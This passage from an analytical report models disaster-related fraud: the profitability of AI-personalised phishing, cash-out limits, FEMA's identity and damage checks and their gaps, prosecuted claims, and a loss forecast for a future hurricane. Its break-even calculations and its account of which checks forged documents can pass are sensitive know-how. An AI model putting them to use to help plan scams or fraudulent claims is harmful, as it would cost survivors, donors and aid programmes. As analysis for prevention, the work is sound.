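| Money taken | $1,250 | $3,200 | $7,730 |
| Left after cash-out | $620 | $1,600 | $3,870 |
| Cost of the emails | $100 | $400 | $6,660 |
| Profit | $520 | $1,200 | −$2,800 |
| Profit if only 0.6% of clickers pay | $60 | $10 | −$5,680 |

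At the median rate, AI personalisation more than doubles the profit. At the lowest rate it isn't worth using, because the extra clicks bring in barely more than the extra three cents it costs. Personalisation breaks even when a click is worth about 49 cents to the scammer after cash-out, or 72 cents if it multiplies clicks by only 1.7. Gifts to disaster appeals are often small. With a $50 gift, a click is worth about 59 cents, so personalising these appeals is close to break-even. The break-even value will fall as AI gets cheaper.

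Hand-written scam emails are unprofitable when the average victim loses $136. They would be more profitable than using AI once that loss passes about $375, if the scammer has only a short list of targets and plenty of time. Scammers who go after large sums had good reason to personalise their emails long before AI.

These profits are far lower than those in Heiding and colleagues' analysis, which found that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They used a click rate of 54% and, as they acknowledge, left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. They estimated that the software would cost about $16,000 to build, which a scammer would recover after about 10,000 emails at the median rate, or about 135,000 using the figures in the table. Both email counts are probably too high now that AI can write much of the software.

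### When moving the money is the limit

The calculation so far assumes that the scammer can cash out any amount. Suppose instead that they control two bank accounts, and that the bank closes each one after it has received $5,000. They can then take at most $10,000, however good the emails are. They reach that limit after about 31,000 AI-personalised emails, which cost $1,250, or about 80,000 generic emails, which cost $800. So the generic emails leave them with more money.

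Generic emails are more profitable here because AI personalisation costs four times as much per email but brings in only about 2.6 times as many clicks. This is true whatever the loss per victim, as long as there are enough people to write to. Personalisation would become more profitable if it cost less than about 1.6 cents an email, but even then the scammer would save only a few hundred dollars and still take $10,000.

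Personalisation is therefore most useful when targets are scarce and accounts are plentiful. Only so many households are hit by a single flood, and a scammer with one chance to reach each of 5,000 would want the best message available. At $136 per victim, though, personalised emails would bring in only about $340 more than generic ones across all 5,000. Donors are far more numerous, so someone running a fake appeal has less reason to tailor it and more reason to worry about how long the payment page will stay up.

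Nobody has measured how often cash-out is the real limit on scammers, but some signs suggest that it matters. The scam compounds gave cash-out to senior staff. PayPal suspended @TurkeyRelief's account after $900. An 85-year-old retired doctor who volunteered for Heiding and Lermen's study said he had recently nearly lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. Large losses make cash-out harder, since one victim losing $39,900, the average in the FBI's AI-related complaints, would fill eight of the accounts in the example.

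If scammers are limited by how much stolen money they can move, better messages affect who loses money and how quickly more than they affect the total lost. The total would rise if AI made it easier to get accounts, for instance with forged identity documents that pass a bank's checks.

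## Forged identities, documents and damage photographs

Offenders can use forged papers to open the bank accounts they need and to support false claims for relief or insurance money. How much the papers help a claim depends on what the payer already knows. FEMA usually knows nothing about an applicant before the disaster, so it has to establish who they are, whether they live at the address, whether they own it and whether the disaster damaged it. An insurer has already sold the customer a policy on a particular house, so it mostly has to check the damage. Aid programmes therefore have a bigger problem with forged identity papers than insurers do, while insurers have more trouble with forged photographs.

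### What each check relies on

FEMA first searches public records to confirm that applicants live in or own the home, and an inspector asks for proof only if the search fails, according to GAO's *FEMA Housing Inspections*, an October 2022 audit. The inspector also records the cause of the damage, the size of the home and how many people live there.

| Question | Evidence that AI can imitate | Evidence that a forged file does not change |
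| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is applying? | Scanned identity card, selfie, face on a video call | Government records of names and Social Security numbers |
| Do they live there? | Lease, utility bill | Public records, or an inspector who finds someone else living there |
| Do they own it? | Deed, tax bill | The county's property register |
| Did the disaster damage it? | Photographs, video, repair estimate | A site visit, or aerial images from another source |

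Someone who has stolen a survivor's details can often pass the record checks without forging anything, because the name, number and address all belong to the same person. If the fire destroyed the survivor's house, the damage is genuine too. Forgery matters more to people who claim for a home they have no connection with, since the records will not support the claim.

Real photographs were weak evidence of damage even before AI. In May 2020 a FEMA official compared exterior photographs of about 21 homes with the damage levels that inspectors had assigned without visiting. The official agreed with the assigned level in seven cases, disagreed in three and could not tell in the other 11, often because the photographs did not show enough. In one example, a difference of one damage level changed a homeowner's award by between $2,400 and $11,700, so even a small exaggeration could be worth thousands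 of dollars.

### When the inspector stopped visiting

Because of the pandemic, FEMA's inspectors began questioning applicants remotely in March 2020 instead of meeting them at the property. FEMA told GAO that it had seen more potential fraud since 2017, particularly since this change. Of 23 inspectors GAO interviewed in December 2021, 17 thought fraud had probably increased. One said she was qualified to inspect damage but not to decide whether to believe an applicant.

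Those are the opinions of a small group of inspectors, and applicants also had more reason to cheat during a recession. But the interviews took place almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the inspectors were describing the effect of ordinary lies and stolen identities on a programme that had stopped looking at houses.

FEMA tried to compensate for the suspension of full home visits. In November 2020 it began requiring all applicants to prove their identity and residence before an inspection, but it dropped the rule in September 2021 because low-income applicants found it harder to meet. From June 2021 inspectors viewed the outside of homes in person, partly because meeting applicants face to face can deter fraud. FEMA planned to resume full visits in June 2022 but kept the option of remote inspections. A 2018 risk study for FEMA had listed forged identity documents and the inability to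 inspect among the causes of the agency's main fraud risks, and FEMA had not updated the study four years later.

Visits also never covered every applicant. A summary of the same audit, GAO's *Disaster Assistance* (2022), reports that FEMA authorised inspections for about half of its 2.7 million applicants between January 2018 and November 2021. During the remote period, people who reported minor damage got no automatic inspection, and without one they could not receive repair money. This rule protected the larger payments but shut out honest people who had underestimated their damage.

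### Claims after Helene, Milton and the Los Angeles fires

FEMA has published no count of forged or stolen applications for the disasters of 2024 and 2025. The closest figures are the totals in GAO's April 2026 *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, which run through September 2025.

| Disaster | Applications | Applicants who received aid | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurricane Helene, 2024 | 1,515,910 | 815,483 | 54% |
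| Hurricane Milton, 2024 | 1,078,702 | 300,891 | 28% |
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | 274,663 | 35,027 | 13% |
| Texas floods, 2025 | 10,645 | 3,752 | 35% |

A refusal isn't proof of fraud, even in the Los Angeles row, which looks suspicious because there were about 17 applications for each structure destroyed. The fires destroyed more than 16,000 structures, according to the Long Beach Post, but many buildings hold several households, and smoke damages homes that the fire never reaches. FEMA does not pay for what insurance covers, and local officials told GAO that many survivors applied just to see whether they qualified. FEMA also sent some applicants letters headed "assistance not approved" when it only wanted their insurance papers. If 1% of the refused Los Angeles applications were fraudulent, that would be about 2,400 attempts, but the totals are not enough to confirm or rule out that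 number. DHS OIG has found that FEMA's system did not record this aid in a way that allowed an accurate error rate to be calculated.

One family whose house burned down in the Palisades fire tried to register with FEMA and learned that someone had already done so in the husband's name, with a different phone number and e-mail address. The Dallas Express, retelling a Los Angeles Times story, says that they reported the theft and tried again the next day, but were told their address was "locked up". The thief did not need a forged face or photograph to register. FEMA's freeze was a reasonable response to fraud, but it kept the real survivors waiting.

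A FEMA spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that identity theft was not uncommon after a disaster but did not affect every registration (*They lost everything in the Palisades fire. Then, someone stole their identities*, 2025). She did not know whether the fires had led to more thefts than other disasters. After the Texas floods, The Kerr County Lead reported two local cases in *FEMA warns Texas flood survivors of identity theft, fraudulent claims*.

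Site visits still catch some of these claims. FEMA's *Be Alert to Fraud After Hurricane Helene in Florida* (2024) tells residents that if an inspector visits and they have not applied, a thief may have used their details. This works less well after a fire that has emptied the neighbourhood, because nobody is home to tell the inspector they never applied.

Most of the people whom prosecutors have charged are accused of something simpler than identity theft, which is claiming for a home they did not own or live in:

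- In March 2025 the Justice Department announced the arrest of three people, two in Southern California and one in Texas, over claims for the Los Angeles fires.
- The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *Three Charged With FEMA Fraud During LA Wildfire Recovery* (2025) describes two local men and a woman from Louisiana who allegedly obtained more than $40,000 by posing as residents.
- A tenant in Compton agreed to plead guilty to obtaining about $17,351 by saying that the fires had damaged her rented home, according to MyNewsLA's *Compton Woman Likely to Plead Guilty to FEMA Benefits Fraud* (2026).
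- A Hawaii man received a sentence for claims over both the 2023 Lahaina fire and the Palisades fire, as Claims Journal's *Man Sentenced Over False FEMA Claims for Lahaina, California Wildfires* (2026) reports.
- In North Carolina, a grand jury indicted a man for claiming Helene damage to a property in which he allegedly had no interest, according to HSToday's *Man Indicted for FEMA Fraud Over False Tropical Storm Helene Disaster Claim*.

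There seems to be no public case from Helene, Milton or the fires in which investigators established that a claimant used AI. CBS News reports that the charges in the county cases include offering a "false or forged instrument", but that can mean an untrue application form, so the charge doesn't show that anybody forged a supporting document. The absence of AI from the charges isn't strong evidence that claimants didn't use it. A prosecutor has to prove that the lease was false but doesn't have to prove which software produced it, and a well-made forgery that FEMA accepted would not have led to a charge. Still, the fraud in the cases that came to light required little more than a false statement about an address.

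### Forgery on a large scale without AI

Fraud rings were filing false claims in bulk before AI could help them. In 2019 prosecutors charged two Maryland men over applications for small emergency payments FEMA made after Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. The group bought hundreds of prepaid debit cards and applied using stolen personal details, according to WTOP's *2 Md. men accused of plotting scheme to steal $8 million* (2019). FEMA allegedly loaded at least $8 million onto the cards at $500 a claim, or about 16,000 successful claims, according to HSToday. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, each card received at least 16 payments on average.

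If each application took ten minutes to fill in, the work would have taken about 2,700 hours, well over a year for one person, and earned $3,000 an hour. Even if FEMA had refused nine applications out of ten, it would have earned $300 an hour. An AI agent could do that typing for very little money, but the typing did not limit the profits.

A more elaborate scheme followed Hurricane Ida in 2021. *Woman who stole $1.7M meant for hurricane victims gets prison time* (Casiano, 2026) reports that a Pennsylvania woman submitted fraudulent documents for nearly 200 people and demanded half of each payout. The scheme took $1.7 million, or roughly $8,500 a person, so her half was worth up to about $4,250 a file, enough to justify spending a whole day forging each set of papers. AI would have saved her time, but she would still have needed 200 names and somewhere to send the money. She received five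 years in prison.

### Damage photographs and insurers

Insurers talk about AI far more than relief agencies do, but they have published little data on its use in fraud. No insurer or regulator seems to have released the share of storm or fire claims found to include an altered or AI-generated damage photograph.

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from Aviva, a large British insurer, which stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025 and says that fraudsters increasingly use AI-generated images and documents (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused*). The record could reflect more fraud, but also better detection or the customers Aviva gained by buying a rival, Direct Line, that year. The total also covers motor and life insurance and includes fraud without AI.

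Other accounts are mostly warnings. Speakers at ITC Vegas, an insurance technology trade fair, said that fake claims were outpacing the industry's defences, according to Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026). Australian insurers made a similar complaint about doctored photographs and invented paperwork in Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026). They see the claims, so their warnings are worth considering, but companies also sell detection software at trade fairs. The "major rise" in Cawley's *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud* (2026) calls for the same caution, since the headline praises the kind of product that data companies sell to insurers.

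Insurers, unlike most aid programmes, are vulnerable to exaggerated claims from genuine customers. A policyholder can take a real photograph of a wet carpet and make the damage look worse, and no identity or property record will contradict it. In *Axa’s Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud* (Hughes, 2026), AXA's claims director, Karl Parr, worries about this sort of opportunist. Before image generators, exaggerating damage in a picture took some skill with editing software, so if AI is bringing new people into fraud anywhere, small insurance claims are the most likely place. Insurers may be adding to the risk by automating their own claims handling. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, show how a model can classify car damage from photographs, and warn that similar tools can invent the photographs and paperwork.

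In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports that Sarah Durkin, who directs investigations at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, fears that people are dismissing genuine footage as AI. Detection software could add to this problem. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 storm claims contain fake pictures, and that a detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It flags 1,600 false claims and 4,900 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged claims are honest. Such a detector is accurate enough for choosing which houses to visit, but not for deciding which claims to refuse.

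In car lending, the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an American industry body, sees borrowers using synthetic identities and AI-faked pay stubs, according to *Auto finance fraud reaches $10.4 billion as criminals shift from theft* (Recamara, 2026). The $10.4 billion covers all auto finance fraud, so it doesn't show how much AI added.

### Student aid and the cost of applying

Programmes that pay people without meeting them can be defrauded with fake or stolen identities, as has happened with American student aid. Offenders enrol these "ghost students" in online college courses to collect federal grants and loans, and the "students" then disappear. In October 2026 prosecutors announced the first charges in a wider investigation, against five people accused of seeking about $2.9 million in apparently separate schemes, according to *Federal Prosecutors Charge Five in Alleged $2.9 Million Student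 Aid Fraud Schemes* (2026). They also allege that the five worked with foreign nationals. The charges are identity theft, wire fraud conspiracy and theft of government property, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

The case is better evidence about remote applications than about AI. It also suggests that the same stolen identities are used to defraud disaster aid and other programmes. The group accused of aid fraud after the 2017 hurricanes allegedly also used stolen identities to claim tax refunds, unemployment benefits and Social Security benefits. Stolen identities are a known risk across federal benefits, but GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) found that agencies had not fully assessed their risks in 20 large programmes that states run with federal money.

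Automation matters most where false claims rarely succeed. If one false application in a thousand wins a $500 payment, a person filing six an hour earns an average of $3 an hour and will probably give up. Someone using software to file thousands for a cent or two each would make a good profit. Better checks would then reduce the number of false claims paid without reducing the number filed, and staff would have to find the honest applicants among the false ones. About 70% of FEMA's applicants now apply online, so the agency is exposed to mass automated filing, although nobody has reported it happening after a disaster.

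### How much AI adds to stolen data

A rough formula separates the effect of better forgeries from that of stolen data:

chance of payment = [m + (1 − m) × d] × s

Here m is the chance that official records match the claim, d is the chance that a reviewer accepts a document when the records don't match, and s is the chance that the claim survives a site visit. Better forgeries raise d. In the invented example below, AI doubles d from 30% to 60%, and one false claim in ten survives a visit.

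| Claimant | m | Paid without a visit, before AI and with it | Paid after a visit, before AI and with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thief using a real survivor's details | 80% | 86%, then 92% | 8.6%, then 9.2% |
| Person claiming a stranger's home in their own name | 0% | 30%, then 60% | 3%, then 6% |

AI doubles the second claimant's chances but barely changes those of the thief, who relies mainly on stolen data. An inspector's visit cuts both claimants' chances by 90%, however good the documents are. In practice it would probably stop fewer thieves than that, because an inspector who finds a real survivor's house in ruins will confirm the damage. Small emergency payments are the easiest to steal because agencies make them before anyone visits, so s is 100%.

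Record checks don't stop every forgery, because agencies must let people correct errors in the records. Renters, people who have recently moved and families who inherited a house without changing the deed may need to send documents instead. Where official records are poorer, more disaster claims will depend on documents that AI can imitate, and refusing those documents would hurt survivors who have no other proof.

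## A forecast for the next large disaster

In the cases so far, the largest losses came when governments paid people whom officials had never met, and AI played little or no part in those losses.

| Case | Offenders | Targets | Weak or missing guardians | Scale | Who lost most | AI's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Katrina and Rita relief, 2005 | Residents, outsiders, identity thieves | FEMA, Red Cross | No identity check on phone claims, few home visits | $600 million to $1.4 billion in improper payments | FEMA | None |
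| Pandemic relief, 2020 to 2023 | Identity thieves, gangs, business owners | Unemployment offices, SBA | Applicants vouched for themselves | $136 billion to $335 billion in estimated fraud | Relief programmes | Almost none |
| Pandemic scams on the public, 2020 | Probably existing scammers | Online shoppers and daters | Mainly the buyer's own caution | British recorded fraud up 28.5%, then near normal | Individuals | Almost none |
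| Scams on displaced Americans, 2022 to 2024 | Contractors, impostors | Displaced households | Scattered neighbours, busy agencies | About 2 million people a year with a suspicious offer | Survivors | Unknown |
| Disaster appeals, 2023 to 2026 | Operators of social media accounts and websites | Donors | Platforms, users who check pictures | At most $400 in published losses | Donors | Some images, perhaps text |
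| Claims after Helene, Milton and the Los Angeles fires | People claiming others' homes, identity thieves | FEMA | Record checks that a stolen identity can pass | No published fraud count | FEMA, and survivors whose names thieves used | None established |

Both big relief cases happened because offenders could claim from a distance, the payer checked too little before paying, and almost nobody got caught. They differ mainly in how much money was available. The pandemic programmes handled more than 300 times as much as FEMA did after Katrina and Rita, and lost a broadly similar share. The Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* puts pandemic relief fraud at over $300 billion, near the top of the range in the table.

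Overpayments are still hard to recover. The Department of Homeland Security has identified $547 million in overpayments and recovered $28 million, or 5%, according to the government's 2026 payment accuracy page. A year after Katrina, FEMA had recovered 2.4% of the overpayments it had found.

AI appears mostly in the cases with the smallest known losses, and the two cases with the largest losses happened too early to involve it. A forecast therefore has to start with losses from fraud without AI and then estimate how AI would change them.

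### A hurricane with $5 billion in aid

The following calculation is original. No agency or published study contains it, and several of its inputs are guesses. It adds up losses in three channels:

loss = (A × s) + (N × r × L) + (D × d)

A is the aid FEMA pays to households, and s is the share that goes to fraud. N is the number of survivors scammers approach, r is the share of them who lose money, and L is their average loss. D is the total that people give, or try to give, to relief appeals, and d is the share that goes to fake ones.

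This forecast assumes that a hurricane strikes the United States in 2027 and leads FEMA to pay $5 billion to households. GAO reports that FEMA paid households a total of $3.2 billion after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the Los Angeles fires and the Texas floods, including more than $2 billion for Helene. It paid about $7 billion after Katrina and Rita. After the four recent disasters, FEMA paid an average of about $2,800 to each household that received aid. At that average, $5 billion would reach about 1.8 million households.

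The formula leaves out insurance fraud, corrupt rebuilding contracts and disaster loans to businesses. Insurance fraud could be larger than everything in the formula, but there is no measured rate to use for it.

### Losses without AI

**Benefit fraud.** GAO's 3% rate for Hurricane Sandy would mean $150 million in improper payments, and its 16% rate for Katrina and Rita would mean $800 million. Both rates include honest mistakes, so they are upper bounds on the kinds of fraud that GAO tested for. The middle case uses the 8.56% that the Department of Homeland Security estimated for Katrina, which gives $428 million. All three cases assume that half of the improper money is fraud.

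There is no up-to-date rate to replace these. The department's 2026 figures include error rates of 0.8% for FEMA's funeral aid and 1.17% for its Public Assistance grants, but the department did not test household aid. HSToday reports that between 2015 and 2019 FEMA asked for less than 1% of household aid back, on average, which counts only the errors FEMA found.

At the other extreme, HSToday's *FEMA COVID-19 Pandemic Response Allowed More Than $13 Billion in Improper Payments* reports that inspectors found more than $13.5 billion in improper payments in the pandemic response, for which FEMA had received about $98 billion in extra funds. That is up to 14% of the funding, though FEMA had other money as well and household aid was only part of the response.

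Two recent changes suggest the Sandy rate is too low a forecast. A household can now receive up to $43,600 for housing and another $43,600 for other needs, compared with $26,200 in total in 2005, so a false claim can pay much more. FEMA also simplified its paperwork for continued housing aid in 2024. But its identity checks are much better than in 2005, and in September 2026 the Treasury began offering to validate bank accounts before payment.

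**Scams on survivors.** About 69% of displaced adults told the Census Bureau that they had received an offer that seemed like a scam. If the same share of the 1.8 million aided households received one, scammers would approach about 1.25 million of them. The true share may differ because many aided households would not have had to leave home. In England and Wales, 3% of people who received a phishing message replied or clicked. If 10%, 30% or 50% of those who respond lose money, the loss rate among all recipients is 0.3%, 0.9% or 1.5%.

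The low case uses an average loss of $1,090, the Bureau of Justice Statistics figure for ordinary fraud. The middle case uses $2,600, roughly the average deposit that the contractor in Sarasota County took. The high case assumes $5,000. In the middle case, 0.9% of 1.25 million people, or 11,250, become victims and lose a total of $29 million.

Scams on donors are the channel with the least evidence. The calculation assumes $500 million in donations, of which fake appeals take 0.1%, 0.5% or 2%. At 2%, losses would be $10 million, more than the $7.9 million that people reported to the FBI for all charity fraud in 2025. Most victims don't report, so $10 million is possible, but no documented fake disaster appeal has taken close to that much.

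| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid to households | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Improper share of aid | 3% | 8.56% | 16% |
| Fraud as a share of improper payments (assumed) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Households approached by scammers | 1.25 million | 1.25 million | 1.25 million |
| Share of those who lose money (partly assumed) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Average loss | $1,090 | $2,600 | $5,000 (assumed) |
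| Donations (assumed) | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Share diverted (assumed) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

### What AI does to each input

AI can multiply some of these inputs but has little effect on others. In the table below, a factor of 1 means no effect. The low case uses 1 throughout because it assumes that checks and cash-out, not the quality of the deception, determine how much offenders can take.

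| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid to households | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraudulent share of aid | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Households approached | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share who lose money | 1 | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| Average loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Donations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of donations diverted | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

AI does not affect the amount of aid, which depends on the size of the storm and FEMA's rules. The calculation also assumes that AI does not change how much people want to give.

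How much the fraudulent share of aid grows depends on who is claiming. In the invented example of forged documents, better forgeries raised an identity thief's chance of payment by about 7% but doubled it for someone claiming a stranger's home. If a tenth of benefit fraud depends on forged documents, fraud would rise by about 16%, which the middle case rounds up to a factor of 1.2. If half does, the factor is about 1.5. The middle case seems more realistic, since most of the people charged after the Los Angeles fires had just lied about an address.

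Labour limited a few benefit schemes, such as one in which a woman submitted false papers for nearly 200 people after Hurricane Ida. Bulk claims like those after the 2017 hurricanes depend instead on stolen names and debit cards, which AI doesn't directly supply.

Scammers already approach most displaced people. If the share is now 69%, it can grow by a factor of at most 1.45. AI could also increase the number of offers each person gets, which would raise the share who lose money.

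Cheap labour should affect survivors most through that share. In the German phishing experiment, personalised emails got about 1.7 times as many clicks in a fair comparison. The high case applies this factor to every approach. The middle case applies it to half of them, because many scams on survivors happen at the front door. In *Protect Against Disaster Relief Scams*, a guide from AARP, an organisation for older Americans, an insurance investigator's spokesman recalls stories of scammers smashing holes in roofs with hammers to imitate hail damage, a tactic that AI does not make more effective.

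A factor of 1 seems right for the average loss, meaning that AI would not change it. In the FBI's 2025 data, the average loss was about twice as large for AI-related complaints as for others, but most of the difference comes from investment scams, which account for 71% of the AI-related losses. Disaster scams are rarely investment schemes, and without those the average is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,000 for the rest. Romance and tech support scams cost victims less on average when AI was involved, and government impersonation cost them only about 10% more.

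Fake appeals have the widest range of factors, because persuading many donors one at a time used to take many people. The AI fundraiser in the Save the Children experiment raised about three times as much per person as professional canvassers, so the high case uses 3. But most fake appeals fail because they lack an audience or a payment company closes the account, and more persuasive conversation doesn't fix either problem. Speed wasn't limiting scammers either, since they register web addresses containing a storm's name as it nears land, according to AARP.

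The FBI's data give some reason to think that even 1.5 is too high. They include only 19 AI-related charity complaints in 2025, with losses of $531,455, or 7% of charity losses. If AI had increased the money diverted by 50%, a third of the total would be due to AI. However, the FBI's figures may be too low, because victims often can't tell that AI wrote an appeal, and the counts by crime type add up to only about 60% of the FBI's AI-related complaints.

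### Subtracting displaced fraud

The forecast counts 25%, 40% and 55% of scams on survivors and donors as new, in line with the rough British estimate for coronavirus incidents in 2020. It counts all benefit fraud as new, since the aid would not exist without the disaster.

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit fraud, without AI | $75 million | $214 million | $400 million |
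| Benefit fraud, with AI | $75 million | $257 million | $600 million |
| Scams on survivors, without AI | $4 million | $29 million | $94 million |
| Scams on survivors, with AI | $4 million | $43 million | $207 million |
| Scams on survivors, with AI, after displacement | $1 million | $17 million | $114 million |
| Scams on donors, without AI | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Scams on donors, with AI | $0.5 million | $3.8 million | $30 million |
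| Scams on donors, with AI, after displacement | $0.1 million | $1.5 million | $16.5 million |
| **Total surge** | **$76 million** | **$276 million** | **$730 million** |
| Part of the surge due to AI | $0 | $49 million | $273 million |

AI adds about a fifth to the surge in the middle case and about 60% in the high case. Benefit fraud makes up 93% of the middle-case total, so the forecast depends mostly on how well FEMA checks claims. In the high case, FEMA loses 12% of its aid to fraud, which is within the 11% to 15% that GAO estimated for pandemic unemployment insurance. Losses that high would require a serious failure of FEMA's controls, but such failures have happened.

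The low case sets nearly every uncertain input at the low end of its range, and the high case sets nearly every one at the high end. This is unlikely to happen by chance, so the two cases are not confidence limits, and the true figure is probably well inside them unless the method itself is wrong.

Survivors' total losses are small, but the burden on individual households is heavy. In the middle case, about 16,700 households lose $2,600 each, many while also paying for somewhere else to live. FEMA can absorb a loss far more easily than they can.

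The results also depend on American relief policy. In a country that gives households little or no cash after a disaster, benefit fraud would mostly disappear and the middle total would fall to about $19 million, assuming people there donated and were scammed at the same rates as Americans.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time in the middle case shows which ones matter most.

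| Input changed | Range tried | Total surge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improper share of aid | 3% to 16% | $109 million to $499 million |
| Fraud as a share of improper payments | 25% to 100% | $147 million to $532 million |
| AI's effect on benefit fraud | 1 to 1.5 | $233 million to $340 million |
| Average loss per survivor | $1,090 to $5,000 | $266 million to $292 million |
| Share of approached survivors who lose money | 0.3% to 1.5% | $264 million to $287 million |
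| Share of scams that are additional | 25% to 55% | $269 million to $283 million |
| Share of donations diverted | 0.1% to 2% | $274 million to $280 million |

The forecast is most sensitive to two inputs unrelated to AI. One is the share of payments that are improper, which depends on FEMA's checks. The other is the share of improper payments that are fraudulent, which is a guess. Learning more about that second share would improve the forecast more than any further experiment with chatbots.

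Benefit fraud also grows with the size of the disaster. In the middle case, each additional $1 billion of aid adds about $51 million of fraud, assuming the share of aid lost to fraud stays the same. The simulation by Lin and colleagues suggests that this share would rise.

### The insurance industry's 10% rule

The National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB) says that fraud after disasters cost up to $9.3 billion in 2023, about 34 times the middle case. The two figures cover different things, since NICB's is for a whole year of disasters and refers mainly to insurance and contractor fraud.

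The number comes from a rule of thumb that has changed over time. NICB (2022) originally estimated that disaster fraud adds 5% to 10% to the claims insurers pay, or $4.6 billion to $9.2 billion for 2021. A year later, a notice from the North Dakota Insurance Department (2023) gave only the upper end, "upwards of 10%" of the $92 billion that insurers had paid. For 2023, Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade magazine, reports NICB's estimate as 10% of more than $93 billion in total catastrophe losses. Total losses include uninsured damage, so the rule now applies to a larger base than it originally did. If insurers had covered half of the $93 billion, the original rule would give $2.3 billion to $4.7 billion.

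NICB's release does not explain where the 5% to 10% comes from. Its only comparison is an FBI finding that insurance fraud may have accounted for $6 billion of the $80 billion in government money for rebuilding after Katrina. Government rebuilding money is separate from insurance claims, so the comparison doesn't support the rule.

A fixed percentage also can't be used to detect a change in fraud. Estimated damage was about $115 billion in 2025, so the 10% rule would put fraud that year at about $11.5 billion even if no contractor had committed fraud. AARP repeats the $9.3 billion figure as 10% of 2023's losses, which it gives as $95 billion, but this adds no evidence for the figure.

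NICB has one figure that could measure change. Reports of contractor fraud rose 38% between 2023 and 2025, according to Carrier Management (2026). PropertyCasualty360 (2026), another trade publication, describes the same figure as a rise in incidents, which is a stronger claim. On the figures above, damage rose about 24% over those years, so reports per dollar of damage rose only about 12%. NICB also runs an annual campaign asking people to report dishonest contractors, and 36 states now support it. The schemes PropertyCasualty360 lists include fake roof damage, inflated bills for drying out houses and falsified documents, and AI would help mainly with the documents.

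The rule could still be roughly right. If the 2027 hurricane did $50 billion of damage and 10% of that went to fraud, the $5 billion would far exceed the losses through the three channels. Insurers hold claims data that could settle whether the rule is right, but they haven't published a sample comparable to GAO's.

### Consultancies' forecasts of AI fraud

The consultancy Deloitte predicts that generative AI could help raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Its specialists scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's complaint data for how much AI might help fraudsters, then assigned each type a growth rate under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. They based these rates on judgement rather than measurement, and the published summary doesn't list them. It gives overall growth of 32% a year, which would bring losses to only about $37 billion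 by 2027.

The $40 billion in the headline is a total, not the amount lost to AI fraud alone. The forecast starts from a figure close to the $12.5 billion in losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2023, nearly all of which would have happened without AI.

That projection has been fairly accurate so far. Growth of 32% a year implies about $21.4 billion for 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But this doesn't show that Deloitte was right about the cause. Reported losses grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, so Deloitte was predicting slower growth than had already occurred without generative AI. AI-related complaints accounted for only 4.3% of losses in 2025, although in many cases victims don't notice that AI was used.

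Deloitte's prediction for business email compromise looks worse. In this type of fraud, a scammer poses as a boss or supplier and asks a company to send money. Deloitte thought AI-assisted email fraud could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 under its aggressive scenario. Reported losses from business email compromise were about $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025. Only $30 million of the 2025 figure came from complaints that mentioned AI.

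A separate Deloitte forecast, based on FTC data, covers scams in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves. Deloitte expects these losses to grow from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year. Its growth rates therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on the database and the kinds of fraud included.

Neither forecast covers disasters, but both help estimate the ordinary level of fraud in 2027. If reported fraud grows by 16% to 32% a year, that level would be about 35% to 74% higher than in 2025, even without a hurricane.

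### What AI experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, including fraud and scams. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts spread their probabilities across five levels of harm for the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

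On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and gave every risk at least a 5% chance even with practical, cost-effective safeguards. A reader could take this to mean that AI fraud has at least a one-in-20 chance of costing $100 billion by 2030.

It's hard to know what that would mean for disasters. At the forecast's high case, it would take about 137 hurricanes to lose $100 billion, so disaster fraud could contribute only a small part of such a loss. At the 2025 level, reported internet crime losses would pass that threshold in five years, reaching $104 billion, while the losses that the FBI links to AI would reach $4.5 billion. An expert's answer would depend heavily on whether they counted all fraud that used AI or only the losses AI had added.

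Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. The study defines "substantial" financial harm as $1 million to $100 million and "severe" harm as $100 million to $10 billion. The middle forecast of $276 million would count as severe, but the $49 million that AI adds would only be substantial.

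The experts' ranking of sectors fits the cases better than their probabilities do. They ranked finance among the most vulnerable sectors, with fraud and scams as one of its main risks. Scammers have to collect the money through banks and payment companies, whatever story they tell the victim.

### How to check the forecast

Investigators could test this forecast after the next large hurricane. The ranges below run from the low case to the high case and include AI's effect.

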